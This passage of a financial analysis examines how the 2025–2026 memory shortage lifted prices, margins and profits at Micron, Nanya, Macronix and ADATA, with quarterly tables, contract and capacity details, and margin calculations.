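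How much each unit's margin rose depended more on when its customers had agreed on prices than on whether they used the memory for AI. The cloud unit, which sells the HBM, gained less than ten points. Its customers had fixed their HBM prices before the steepest increases, while buyers of ordinary DRAM had to negotiate again during the shortage. The core data center unit also sells to data centers, but its margin rose 23 points, the same as the automotive unit's and close to the phone and PC unit's 25. The automotive unit's margin was still the lowest of the four, mainly because it had started lowest.

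Storage also helped the core data center unit. Micron's revenue from data center NAND more than doubled in the quarter, after passing $1 billion the quarter before. Micron said AI systems were using more SSDs, partly to hold working data that would otherwise take up scarcer memory.

Micron shipped less to the unit with the highest margin. The company expected data centers to take more than half of the industry's DRAM and NAND bits in 2026, for the first time. It also expected sales of PCs and smartphones to fall by a low-double-digit percentage, partly because their makers could not get enough memory. Supplying a growing cloud company may therefore be worth more over several years than a few extra points of margin from a phone maker whose sales are shrinking.

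### Rationing and the first five-year agreement

Micron also told investors that some key customers were getting only half to two-thirds of the memory they wanted. To fill those orders, it would have to supply these customers with 50–100% more. That would take two to four years at the roughly 20% annual growth in shipments Micron was planning, even if the customers' demand stopped growing. Some of the orders may have been inflated, but the gap would be large even after allowing generously for that.

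In March, Mehrotra announced that Micron had signed its first five-year "strategic customer agreement". Micron says these contracts, unlike its earlier long-term agreements, contain specific commitments over several years. They give the customer a more certain supply and Micron a clearer view of future sales before it pays for new factories.

There is now some evidence that the commitments are firm. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, which are mainly customers' payments for goods it will deliver more than a year later, rose from $568 million at the end of May to $12.9 billion on 3 September, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). A buyer who has prepaid will find it harder to back out if prices fall. But a customer in serious financial trouble could still try to renegotiate, and the contracts have not yet been through a downturn.

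### Capital spending above $25 billion

Micron raised its planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 to more than $25 billion, from about $20 billion in December. Most of the increase was for cleanrooms and the buildings around them. The largest item was a factory site at Tongluo in Taiwan, which Micron had just bought from the chipmaker Powerchip, followed by construction in the United States. Micron expected its construction spending to rise by $10 billion or more in fiscal 2027.

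These were the company's plans in March, with the dates for the second Idaho factory and New York carried over from December:

| Site | Product | Progress by March 2026 | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Purchase complete; second cleanroom to start by about the end of August 2026 | Meaningful shipments from the existing building in fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027 |
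| Idaho, first factory | DRAM | Under construction | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Ground preparation under way | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| New York | DRAM | Construction started | 2030 or later |
| Singapore, new factory | NAND | Decision made to build | First wafers in the second half of 2028 |
| Singapore, packaging plant | HBM | On schedule | Meaningful contribution in 2027 |

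Even the Tongluo building, which already existed, will take at least about a year and a half to add much supply. Micron's growth in 2026 therefore depends on finer manufacturing processes in the factories it already has. By the middle of the year, it expected its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, to account for more than half of its DRAM bits and its newest NAND process, G9, to account for more than half of its NAND bits. But Micron noted that each new process adds fewer extra bits per wafer than earlier ones did.

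Micron had enough cash to invest more. Its operations brought in $89.7 billion over the full fiscal year, and 财联社's figures imply that it spent about $27 billion, less than a third of that, on capital investment. By June, it was planning to return all of its excess cash to shareholders over time, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. This gives some support to IDC's argument that producers are holding back supply on purpose. However, more money could not have finished a cleanroom in time for 2026, and Micron raised its spending plan more than once during the year. How much it builds for 2028 and later will be a better test of whether it is holding back supply.

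### The quarters that followed

Micron forecast revenue of $33.5 billion, give or take $750 million, for the quarter to late May. That was more than its revenue in any full fiscal year up to 2024. On 24 June, Micron (2026) reported actual revenue of $41.46 billion for the quarter.

| Quarter ending | Revenue forecast | Actual revenue | Adjusted gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | $18.7 billion | $23.86 billion | 74.9% | $13.79 billion |
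| 28 May 2026 | $33.5 billion | $41.46 billion | 84.9% | $28.24 billion |
| 3 September 2026 | $50.0 billion | $54.23 billion | 87.0% | $37.70 billion |
| Early December 2026 | $61.5 billion | not yet reported | 86.25% (forecast) | – |

Micron beat its forecast by 28% in the February quarter, 24% in the May quarter and 8% in the September quarter. As price growth slowed and more customers signed long-term agreements, the company's revenue became easier to predict.

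In the May quarter, Micron's revenue rose 74%, its cost of goods sold rose only 5%, and its net profit doubled again. By the margin formula, its prices rose by about two thirds, almost exactly as much as in the previous quarter. The record quarter reported in March therefore included only about half of the rise in Micron's prices during the first five months of 2026.

Micron's fiscal year had 53 weeks, and the extra week made the September quarter 14 weeks long instead of 13. Revenue that quarter rose 31% in total but only about 21% per week. The forecast of $61.5 billion for the following 13-week quarter would be a 13% increase in total but about 22% per week.

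By then the cloud unit had the lowest gross margin of the four, at 83%, compared with 84% for the automotive unit and 90% for each of the other two. The phone and PC unit was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The cloud unit may catch up in 2027. Micron has sold most of its HBM for that year at sharply higher prices and expects the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow, according to 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, a South Korean report.

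Micron forecasts a slightly lower margin for the quarter to early December, which suggests that margins are close to their peak, even though revenue is still growing. Margins could fall a long way before the company lost money. If prices halved from their September-quarter level and costs stayed the same, gross margin would be about 74%, close to the record Micron reported in March, but gross profit would be 57% lower.

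## Nanya: higher profit on fewer bits sold

Nanya had only about 1.6% of the world's DRAM revenue in early 2026, and it sold mainly older types. DDR5 made up roughly 10% of its sales, according to its first-quarter results release (Nanya Technology, 2026). Most of the rest came from DDR4, LPDDR4 and DDR3. *Nanya sales surge as DRAM prices drive margin gains* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the oldest of these as serving devices and industrial systems built on established hardware.

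A processor designed for DDR4 cannot use DDR5, so the maker of a router or factory controller has to redesign and retest the product before switching. That is why customers turned to Nanya when the big three cut back on DDR4 and DDR3.

Nanya's recovery began in the third quarter of 2025, when its prices rose 40% and it shipped over 20% more bits. Taipei Times (2025) attributed the price rise to AI demand and a scarcity of mature chips for non-AI devices. Gross margin rose from −20.6% to 18.5%; the negative margin meant Nanya had been selling memory for less than it cost to make. The firm made its first quarterly profit in about three years.

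AI infrastructure and servers accounted for a little over 20% of Nanya's revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of its other customers, like those of Micron's phone and PC unit, were paying higher prices because of a shortage that data centers had caused.

### The first quarter of 2026

Nanya's revenue was NT$49.09 billion (about US$1.55 billion), 63.1% more than in the previous quarter. Its selling prices rose by more than 70%, while its bit shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage. If shipments fell 5%, the drop would have cut revenue by about NT$1.5 billion at the old prices, while higher prices added about NT$20.5 billion.

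Nearly all of that became profit. Operating profit rose to NT$30.11 billion from the NT$11.78 billion that Han and Strom of DIGITIMES reported for the fourth quarter of 2025, so Nanya kept about 96 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, close to Micron's 98. Net profit was NT$26.06 billion (about US$820 million), up 135% from NT$11.08 billion. It was also more than double what Nanya had earned in its two profitable quarters of 2025 combined. Interest, currency gains and other income from outside the memory business supplied only about 5% of profit before tax. (Press reports also gave a year-on-year increase of 1,442.8%, but that percentage is measured from a loss.)

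Gross margin rose from 49.0% to 67.9%. With a 72% price rise and no change in the cost per bit, the margin formula predicts slightly more:

**1 − (1 − 0.490) ÷ 1.72 = 0.703**

The actual margin was 2.4 points lower, so each bit must have cost more to make. Nanya's total cost of goods sold rose from about NT$15.35 billion to NT$15.77 billion, or 2.8%, while it sold about 5% fewer bits. Cost per bit therefore rose about 8%, or between 7% and 9% if shipments fell by 4–6%.

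The drop in bits sold explains more than half of this increase. A memory factory costs nearly the same to run whether it ships slightly more or slightly less, so spreading that cost over 5% fewer bits raises the cost of each by about 5%. Staff bonuses may account for some of the rest. Nanya sets money aside for them in each quarter's accounts, according to 三立新聞網's *工程師盜竊HKMG技術 南亞科說明* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the firm's October investor conference, so record profits would add to its wage costs.

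Nanya's prices rose much less than the 93–98% that TrendForce found for conventional DRAM contracts, which is harder to explain. Nanya's quarter matches the calendar quarter, and it has no HBM business to hold down its average price. The most likely reason is that some customers had older contracts. *南亞科：Q4毛利率還會再成長 策略夥伴洽談入股搶產能* (林, 2026) reports that Nanya's president, Lee Pei-ing, told investors in October that some long-term contracts had expired only in June. Those customers were presumably still paying earlier prices in the first quarter. If everyone else paid 95% more, contracts at unchanged prices would have had to cover about a quarter of Nanya's sales to account for the gap.

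### Customers become shareholders

On 8 April, Nanya completed a private placement, selling new shares worth NT$78.72 billion (US$2.5 billion) directly to four of its customers rather than on the stock exchange. The four together now own about 10.19% of the company. SanDisk invested about NT$31 billion. Kioxia, Solidigm (an SSD maker owned by SK hynix) and the American networking company Cisco invested about NT$16 billion each.

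SanDisk and Kioxia make NAND but not DRAM, and a data center SSD usually needs both, because it uses DRAM to keep track of where its data is stored. The DRAM is a small part of the drive, but the company can't ship the drive without it. Cisco is in a similar position with its network equipment. Solidigm's purchase is more surprising, since its parent, SK hynix, is the world's second-largest DRAM maker. But SK hynix was giving priority to HBM and server memory, and it may have had little of the DRAM that Solidigm wanted.

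A customer can sign a supply contract without buying shares, and at least two of the four shareholders signed one. Nanya agreed a multi-year DRAM supply deal with SanDisk and a long-term one with Kioxia, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. In its release, Nanya commits to providing all four with "a stable supply of a diverse range of DRAM products", but gives no quantities or prices. It is therefore unclear whether the shareholders get a discount or a limit on price increases, or only assured supply.

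Buying shares in Nanya gives customers some advantages over a contract alone. The money helps pay for the factory that will make their chips. The stake is also a hedge, because if DRAM prices rise, the customers pay more but own part of the company that collects the higher price. It can also give them a say in what Nanya develops. Local press accounts collected in TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Reportedly Sees Double-Digit DRAM Price Gains in Q2* (2026) list three aims: direct involvement in new products, a wider choice of DRAM, and money for new capacity. Nanya and Kioxia are already developing a new type of DRAM together.

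The hedge has paid off so far. Nanya earned about NT$138 billion in the two quarters after the sale, and the four customers' share of that was about NT$14 billion, or 18% of what they had paid. The customers bought their shares at NT$223.9 each, and in mid-October analysts' target prices ranged from NT$635 to NT$800, according to 三立新聞網's *Q3法說會後 南亞科目標價分歧* (2026).

The deal looks expensive for Nanya in hindsight, because it gave up a tenth of the company for less than it later earned in the third quarter alone. But in April Nanya could not count on such profits. It had lost money as recently as the previous summer, and it was about to commit to a factory that would cost several times what the placement raised.

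### Worries about falling spot prices

The sale price of NT$223.9 was about 1% below the latest closing price but 15% below the 30-day average, according to Longport's *$1 Billion Investment! Sandisk Acquires 139 Million Shares of Nanya Technology*, an article on an investor website. Nanya's shares must have fallen sharply in the weeks before the sale. Spot prices for DRAM had also weakened, and some investors may have taken this as a sign that the boom was ending.

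When Nanya presented its results on 13 April, Lee called the weakness a short-term correction and forecast that DRAM prices would rise by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter. As president of a memory maker, he had an interest in saying so. Nanya had told investors in January that customers were ordering more than they needed, according to a news summary reposted in *Nanya expects memory shortage through 1H27 amid surging demand* (NewMaxx, 2026). Those excess orders were a reason for concern because they can disappear quickly once buyers stop fearing a shortage.

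Lee's forecast was very cautious, because Nanya's prices rose by more than 60%. Spot prices were a poor guide to its revenue because much of it came from contracts. By October, long-term agreements lasting three months to three years covered 50–70% of its sales.

### The second and third quarters

The table shows Nanya's results from its last loss-making quarter onward. Price and shipment changes are relative to the previous quarter. The last row combines figures from two 三立新聞網 articles, *南亞科法說 Ｑ3營收驚人數字曝* (2026) and *DRAM漲幅破20%！「這記憶體大廠」Q3財報亮眼 目標價直奔800元* (2026).

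| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Selling price | Bit shipments | Gross margin | Net profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 10.5 | – | – | −20.6% | −4.10 |
| Q3 2025 | 18.8 | +40% | up more than 20% | 18.5% | 1.56 |
| Q4 2025 | 30.1 | up more than 30% | +10–15% | 49.0% | 11.08 |
| Q1 2026 | 49.1 | up more than 70% | down mid-single digits | 67.9% | 26.06 |
| Q2 2026 | 82.5 | up more than 60% | flat | 79.5% | 50.19 |
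| Q3 2026 | 133.6 | up more than 60% | down mid-single digits | 85.7% | 87.63 |

Since the fourth quarter of 2025, Nanya's revenue has more than quadrupled and its net profit has risen almost eightfold, while its shipments have fallen by about a tenth.

The third-quarter price rise stands out because TrendForce estimated that conventional DRAM contract prices rose only 13–18% in those three months. Lee attributed the rise to the contracts that expired in June, which moved to current prices in July. Monthly revenue supports this explanation, since it had jumped by July and has grown slowly since. Han (2026), in *Nanya Technology's October revenue hits record high for 12th consecutive month*, reports NT$46.48 billion for October, 3% more than in September. Because every month had set a record, July revenue must have been at least NT$43.5 billion, compared with an average of NT$27.5 billion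 a month in the second quarter.

Expiring contracts probably explain only part of Nanya's third-quarter price increase. If a quarter of its sales had stayed at fourth-quarter prices until June and then caught up with TrendForce's market average, Nanya's average price would have risen by less than 40% in the third quarter. In the year from the third quarter of 2025, Nanya's revenue rose to 7.1 times its earlier level on about the same number of bits, so its price per bit rose about sevenfold in NT dollars, and slightly less in US dollars because the NT dollar weakened. By TrendForce's figures, conventional DRAM prices as a whole rose to between five and nearly six times their earlier level. Prices of older types must have risen more than the average, or TrendForce's third-quarter estimate was too low, which DRAM makers' total revenue also suggests.

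The next table follows an amount of memory that Nanya would have sold for NT$100 at the end of 2025. Where Nanya reported a mid-single-digit decline in shipments for a quarter, the table uses a figure of 5%.

| Quarter | Price | Cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 100 | 51 | 49 |
| Q1 2026 | 172 | 55 | 117 |
| Q2 2026 | 289 | 59 | 230 |
| Q3 2026 | 492 | 70 | 422 |

Nanya's cost per bit rose nearly 40% in three quarters, with about half of the increase in the last of them. Fewer bits sold, larger bonuses and a shift toward products that cost more to make could all have contributed. The increase reduced Nanya's margin by only a few points in 2026, though in a normal year it would have been a serious problem for a DRAM maker.

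Lee expects prices and gross margin to rise again in the fourth quarter but did not forecast by how much. October's revenue was only about 4% above the monthly average for the third quarter, and Han reports that shipments were falling while prices rose. Unless prices rise faster in November and December, Nanya's fourth-quarter revenue increase will be its smallest since the boom began.

Investors have also asked how long customers will want DDR4. According to 三立新聞網's *南亞科擴大資本支出 未來月產能5萬片* (2026), Lee attributed these doubts to the PC industry's move to DDR5, and said that demand from traditional uses is still strong and that Nanya will keep its present product mix in the short term. In the same article, Lee also played down the expansion of Chinese memory makers, because producers now plan capacity around long-term contracts and have to wait for new buildings and machines.

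That is plausible for 2027, but Nanya is more exposed to Chinese competition than Micron is, because the technology restrictions on CXMT matter less for the older memory types Nanya depends on. If CXMT or one of the big three decided DDR4 was profitable enough to make in volume again, Nanya's prices would probably fall first.

### The new factory

Nanya can't ship many more bits until it opens its new factory, Fab 5A in Linkou, near Taipei. Nanya plans to start installing equipment there in the first quarter of 2027, and Lee expects the plant to contribute to output only at the end of that year. In January, Nanya said new capacity would come online gradually in the first half of 2027. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project, since Nanya said in its April release that it was on schedule.

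The factory should process 30,000 wafers a month in 2028. In July Nanya planned a maximum of 45,000 a month, and in October it raised its target to 50,000 by 2030. A second plant, in Pingtung in southern Taiwan, is due to follow in the second half of 2028 and will stack and package chips for AI products. Nanya has begun delivering small quantities of customized memory for these products.

According to Lee, customers have already secured most of the planned new capacity. Some want to extend three-month contracts to three years or more. Others want to buy shares, as the first four did. Nanya was negotiating with them in October, although in April it had said it had no near-term plans for another placement.

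Fab 5A will cost nearly NT$480 billion (about US$15 billion), about six times what the placement raised. At the third-quarter rate, Nanya would earn that much in less than six quarters. The greater risk comes after the plant opens, when Nanya will have to charge its cost against profit over the years it is in use. Spread evenly over eight years, for example, the charge would be NT$15 billion a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent charge for all of Nanya's existing plants and equipment was about NT$3 billion, judging by the gap between its operating profit and its earnings before depreciation. The new factory will spread the charge over many more bits, and at 2026 prices Nanya could cover it easily. But NT$15 billion is more than the company's entire revenue in the second quarter of 2025.

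## Macronix: a return to profit in older flash memory

Macronix earned NT$1.78 billion (about US$56 million) in the first quarter of 2026, after losing money for more than two years. Its revenue was NT$10.47 billion (about US$330 million), roughly a fifth of Nanya's. Han and Strom counted Macronix's loss in the third quarter of 2025 as its ninth in a row, and the company had a smaller loss in the fourth quarter.

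### What Macronix sells

NOR flash brought in 58% of Macronix's first-quarter revenue and NAND 30%. The company sells two main kinds of NAND. Single-level-cell (SLC) NAND stores one bit per cell, which makes it durable but expensive per bit. Multi-level-cell (MLC) NAND stores two bits per cell. Macronix uses MLC NAND in eMMC, a package that combines the memory with a small controller and that device makers solder onto a circuit board.

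Another 8% came from read-only memory (ROM), whose contents are set permanently at the factory. Macronix used to sell ROM largely for games. The last 4% came from making chips for other firms.

The table gives approximate revenue by product in billions of NT dollars, calculated by multiplying total revenue by each product's share of sales. The data come from Macronix's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results* (2022) and *Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), TrendForce's *Macronix NAND Sales Jump 382% YoY on Samsung’s MLC Exit* (2026) and, for the latest quarter's shares, 黃's *前三季賺逾一股本！旺宏第三季EPS 5.52元創新高 NAND營收占比超車NOR* (2026).

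| Product | Q4 2021 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOR flash | 7.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| NAND flash, including eMMC | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 11.4 |
| ROM | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Chips made for other firms | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 14.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 24.2 |

### How the shortage reached older flash

AI servers use almost none of Macronix's NAND. It became scarce because the large suppliers, starting with Samsung, stopped making this kind of memory while moving factory space to data center products. In October 2025 Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, said Samsung had left the market for low-capacity eMMC and Macronix had a good chance of filling the gap, according to Taipei Times. By January Samsung had officially halted production of MLC NAND, and Han and Strom reported severe shortages and said few manufacturers besides Micron and Kioxia could make it in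 volume.

SLC NAND followed a similar course. In April, analysts cited by TrendForce said that Kioxia and Micron were gradually withdrawing from it. The customers of all three companies then turned to the few remaining suppliers. Winbond benefited as well as Macronix, reporting a significant increase in SLC NAND revenue in the second quarter (Winbond, 2026).

These are tiny markets for a company like Samsung. Even in the third quarter of 2026, after steep price rises, Macronix's entire NAND revenue was roughly US$360 million, less than 1% of what the five largest NAND suppliers had earned in the first quarter. Macronix concentrates on eMMC of 4 to 32 gigabits, or half a gigabyte to 4 gigabytes, for consumer electronics, industrial equipment and cars. (黃 gives the range in gigabytes, which would be eight times as much.)

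NOR flash has a more direct link to AI. Servers need it for start-up code, and data centers are moving from 512-megabit chips to chips of 1 and 2 gigabits, according to 鉅亨網's *【旺宏法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/27* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Macronix's October investor conference. A 2-gigabit chip holds only 256 megabytes, far less than a server's DRAM, but it takes four times as much of a NOR maker's output as a 512-megabit chip. Computers, a category that includes data centers, accounted for 47% of Macronix's NOR revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 37% a year earlier. Macronix would not say how much of that came from data centers alone, but Wu said data-center orders were crowding out other NOR customers.

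### The first quarter of 2026

Revenue rose 71% from a year earlier and 35% from the previous quarter. Gross margin was 40.8%, up 16.6 percentage points from the fourth quarter of 2025 and about 23 points from the first quarter of 2025, when it was about 17.7%.

The accounts in Washinmura's *Macronix* (2026), a repost of the company's stock exchange filing, imply that the cost of goods sold was NT$6.2 billion, only about 6% more than in the previous quarter. If the cost per bit had not changed, Macronix's average price would have risen about 28%. The true rise may have been smaller, because Macronix had idle factory space in 2025, and using more of a factory's capacity lowers the cost of each chip. Macronix had also written down some unsold NOR chips during the slump, and selling those at a better price adds to profit even if production costs stay the same.

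NAND revenue was 382% higher than a year earlier and 90% higher than in the previous quarter. NAND made up less than a third of sales but accounted for more than half of the growth from a year earlier. Revenue from everything else rose about 34% over the same period.

The nearly 40-fold increase in eMMC revenue on the year is a poor guide to its size, because Macronix had only just begun selling eMMC in early 2025. Even if eMMC had made up all of the company's NAND revenue in the first quarter of 2026, eMMC revenue a year earlier would have been only about NT$80 million, or US$2.5 million.

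Macronix earned 68% of its first-quarter net profit in March, but 42% of its revenue, according to figures in Washinmura's *Announcement of stock price fluctuation reaching the standard for public disclosure* (2026). Its pre-tax profit was 32% of revenue in March, compared with 11% in January and February together.

### A recovery, compared with 2021 and 2022

Macronix did not set a record for revenue or profit in the first quarter. Its revenue was higher in six of the eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, and its profit was more than twice as high in the last quarter of 2021.

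| Quarter | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Gross margin | Net profit (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 15.0 | 42.9% | 5.43 |
| Q4 2021 | 14.5 | 47.2% | 3.69 |
| Q1 2025 | 6.1 | 17.7% | −0.87 |
| Q3 2025 | 8.2 | 13.5% | −0.86 |
| Q4 2025 | 7.7 | 24.2% | about −0.3 |
| Q1 2026 | 10.5 | 40.8% | 1.78 |
| Q2 2026 | 19.1 | 64.4% | 7.74 |
| Q3 2026 | 24.2 | 70.5% | 10.95 |

Macronix's profit for the third quarter of 2021 includes a gain from selling an old factory, but its operating profit that quarter, NT$3.5 billion, was still well above the NT$1.9 billion of early 2026. In 2022 the company had three quarters with revenue of NT$11.3–11.6 billion, and its gross margin reached 48%.

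In the first quarter of 2026, Macronix's flash revenue had nearly returned to its previous peak, though the company's total revenue had not. NOR and NAND together brought in about NT$9.2 billion, compared with NT$9.6 billion in the last quarter of 2021. Lower ROM revenue accounted for almost four fifths of the gap in total revenue between the two quarters. Some of that difference is seasonal, because Macronix's main ROM customer buys more at certain times of year.

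Macronix's recovery was still faster than planned. In October 2025 Wu had described a 40% gross margin as a long-term aim, and the company reached it two quarters later. Even so, Macronix made a net loss of NT$659 million over the four quarters to March 2026.

### Monthly price negotiation

By April, Macronix had raised its prices for NOR and SLC NAND and begun negotiating them monthly. TrendForce reported that analysts expected the company's contract prices for both to rise nearly 100% in the second quarter. A supplier that fixes its prices for three months misses much of such a steep increase.

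Suppose the market price starts at 100 and doubles over a quarter in three equal monthly steps, or halves in the same way. The table compares a supplier that charges each month's market price with one that charges the first month's price all quarter.

| | First month | Second month | Third month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price doubles, monthly negotiation | 126 | 159 | 200 | 162 |
| Price doubles, quarterly negotiation | 126 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
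| Price halves, monthly negotiation | 79 | 63 | 50 | 64 |
| Price halves, quarterly negotiation | 79 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The supplier with monthly prices earns 28% more in the rising quarter and about 19% less in the falling one. Macronix also had no long-term agreements with customers as of October, according to 鉅亨網. Wu said he would sign only contracts that were fair to both sides. Micron and Nanya, by contrast, were giving up some flexibility in exchange for multi-year commitments.

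Macronix's monthly revenue rose 34% from March to April, to NT$5.91 billion, and another 6% in May, based on the monthly figures in 高 (2026), *旺宏、威剛5月營收開獎 4檔記憶體業績一文看*. Such a large increase at the start of the quarter suggests that some customers were still paying prices set each quarter and that new prices took effect in April, though shipments also vary from month to month.

### A ceiling of 25,000 wafers a month

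Macronix could not take on all the customers that the large suppliers had stopped serving. In April Wu said it could process about 25,000 wafers a month in total, fewer than Nanya plans to process in its new factory alone in 2028. Macronix's plants for 12-inch wafers, the largest standard size, were already full, and it expected to use all of its capacity in the second half of the year. After that, any increase in output would have to come from existing machines.

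Macronix planned to spend NT$22 billion (about US$700 million), mainly for eMMC, but new equipment was slow to arrive. Other chipmakers, including TSMC, were building factories and ordering equipment at the same time, and Wu expected most of Macronix's equipment to arrive only in the first half of 2027.

In April Macronix had no plans to spend more than NT$22 billion. It later added NT$15.8 billion, for a total of NT$37.8 billion. Wu said in October that the first NT$22 billion would lead to mass production in the second half of 2027 and that the additional money might not add output until 2028.

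Macronix can afford the plan. Its operations generated NT$13.4 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of the plan's total. It spent NT$4.4 billion on capital investment that quarter, up from NT$0.3 billion a year earlier.

Macronix wants to use the new capacity, none of which is for NOR, to make eMMC with 3D NAND, which fits more bits on each wafer by stacking memory cells in layers. It plans to make a 96-layer version its main process for eMMC in 2027 and considers that version clearly more profitable than its older flat NAND. But at the October conference it would not say how many more bits it gets from each wafer.

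### The second and third quarters

Macronix set revenue and profit records in the second quarter and again in the third. Second-quarter revenue rose 83% from the first quarter to NT$19.1 billion, and net profit more than quadrupled, according to StorageNewsletter's *Macronix*. Cost of goods sold rose only about 10%. By the margin formula, the average price rose by about two thirds. Analysts had expected NOR and SLC NAND prices to rise more than that, nearly doubling, but the average also includes eMMC, and 三立新聞網 reported in July that spot prices for some low-capacity eMMC were weak.

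In the third quarter, revenue rose another 27% and net profit 42%. Revenue for the first nine months reached NT$53.8 billion, more than in all of 2021, and NAND overtook NOR as the largest product. In both quarters, about 93 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became gross profit, but only about 80 cents became operating profit. Nanya had kept about 96 cents in the first quarter. Macronix's rules reserve 15% of profit for employees, which probably explains most of the difference.

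NOR shipments fell about 12% in the third quarter while NOR revenue rose 21%, so the average NOR price rose about 37%. Wu said that demand was still strong and that shipments fell because Macronix had moved some NOR capacity to NAND.

That capacity does not seem to have produced much extra NAND yet. Analysts cited in *旺宏股民心淌血！近4個月股價崩近5成 今法說能成救命稻草？* (黃, 2026) estimated that SLC NAND prices rose 70–100% in the quarter and eMMC prices 20–30%. Revenue rose 55% for NAND other than eMMC and 27% for eMMC. If the estimates are right, Macronix shipped less SLC NAND than in the second quarter and about the same amount of eMMC. Converting production lines had interrupted output, and the share of usable eMMC chips was improving more slowly than analysts had expected. A chip also takes five to six months to make. Macronix's inventory rose by NT$1.8 billion to NT$11.5 billion, mostly in unfinished chips,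 some of which should reach customers in the following quarters.

Investors had already become more cautious. Macronix's share price peaked at NT$192 in June, had nearly halved by late October, and had fallen to NT$75.8 by early November. One brokerage had forecast that revenue would grow about 20% in the fourth quarter. October's revenue was NT$8.41 billion, less than 1% above September's, so Macronix would need to average about NT$10.3 billion in November and December to meet that forecast.

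On 2 November Wu predicted that the memory industry would do well until 2030 and that prices would be no worse than they were at the time. In September TrendForce had forecast that prices for high-capacity NOR would rise by as much as 110% in the second half of the year. But by 3 December spot prices for memory had fallen 20% in three weeks, according to 鉅亨網. Spot prices can fall without contract prices falling too, as happened in the spring. If contract prices do follow this time, the lower prices will show up in Macronix's accounts sooner than in Micron's or Nanya's, because Macronix negotiates its prices monthly.

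## ADATA: a module maker's profit from stock bought earlier

DRAM products made up 67% of ADATA's sales in March 2026 and SSDs 26%, according to its monthly sales report (ADATA, 2026). As a module maker, ADATA has to buy memory at the market price before it can sell any, so a price rise increases its revenue first and its costs some months later. Most of its record first-quarter profit came from that delay.

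### The first quarter of 2026

On 28 April, ADATA (2026) reported revenue of NT$26.10 billion (about US$830 million) and net profit for shareholders of NT$9.53 billion (US$302 million). The table shows the accounts in billions of NT dollars.

| | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9.91 | 15.85 | 26.10 |
| Cost of goods sold | 8.54 | 8.18 | 11.56 |
| **Gross profit** | 1.36 | 7.67 | 14.54 |
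| Gross margin | 13.7% | 48.4% | 55.7% |
| Operating expenses | 0.94 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| **Operating profit** | 0.42 | 5.60 | 12.28 |
| Profit before tax | 0.74 | 5.65 | 12.84 |
| **Net profit** | 0.55 | 4.32 | 9.98 |
| Net profit for ADATA's shareholders | 0.53 | 4.13 | 9.53 |

Revenue rose by about NT$16.2 billion from a year earlier, while the cost of goods rose by only about NT$3.0 billion, so gross profit rose by NT$13.2 billion. Operating expenses more than doubled but used up only NT$1.3 billion of that increase.

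ADATA said its shareholders' profit rose "17-fold" and its operating profit 28-fold, making them 18 and 29 times as large as a year earlier. Both increases are so large mainly because ADATA earned very little in the first quarter of 2025. If its shareholders' profit that quarter had been NT$0.1 billion lower, the same result in 2026 would have been a 21-fold rise. Compared with the fourth quarter of 2025, when memory prices were already climbing, profit rose 131%.

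The fourth quarter is also a better starting point for comparing ADATA with the chip makers. From then to the first quarter of 2026, ADATA's cost of goods rose 41%, while Nanya's rose 2.8% and Macronix's about 6%. ADATA kept about 65 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating profit, and Nanya kept 96 cents.

ADATA probably didn't sell more memory in the first quarter than in the fourth. Its revenue rose 65%, while contract prices rose 93–98% for conventional DRAM and probably more than 55–60% for NAND. If ADATA's prices kept pace, it sold roughly a tenth fewer bits, and its cost per bit rose by more than half. So ADATA was already paying much more for its chips, but its selling prices had risen even faster.

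### How the inventory gain works

Suppose a module maker buys a chip for $10.00 and normally sells it for $11.60. That is a markup of 16%, about the same as ADATA's in early 2025, and it gives a gross margin of just under 14%. If memory prices rise 90% while the chip is in the warehouse, the module maker can sell it for $22.04 and keep $12.04 of that. For stock bought one quarter before sale:

**margin = 1 − 1 ÷ [(1 + usual markup) × (1 + price rise)]**

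If a module maker buys a chip for $10 and applies a 16% markup, a 90% price rise before the sale gives it a margin of about 55%, close to ADATA's actual 55.7%. If prices fall 20% instead, the chip sells for $9.28, a loss of 72 cents. The module maker breaks even if prices fall about 14%.

This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that all of the stock was exactly one quarter old and that ADATA's selling prices moved with contract prices. The close match is partly luck, because some errors offset each other. ADATA also sells SSDs, whose prices rose less than DRAM prices, but some of its stock was probably more than a quarter old and therefore cheaper. For the fourth quarter of 2025, when DRAM contract prices rose 45–50%, the formula gives a margin of 41–43%, but the actual margin was 48.4%.

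ADATA's usual markup is also uncertain. Its gross margin for the first nine months of 2024 was 24.34%, which ADATA (2024) called a record for that part of the year and attributed to effective inventory management. That margin corresponds to a markup of about 32%. With this higher markup, a 90% price rise gives a margin of 60%, not much more than with the lower one, but a 20% price fall leaves a small gross profit instead of a loss.

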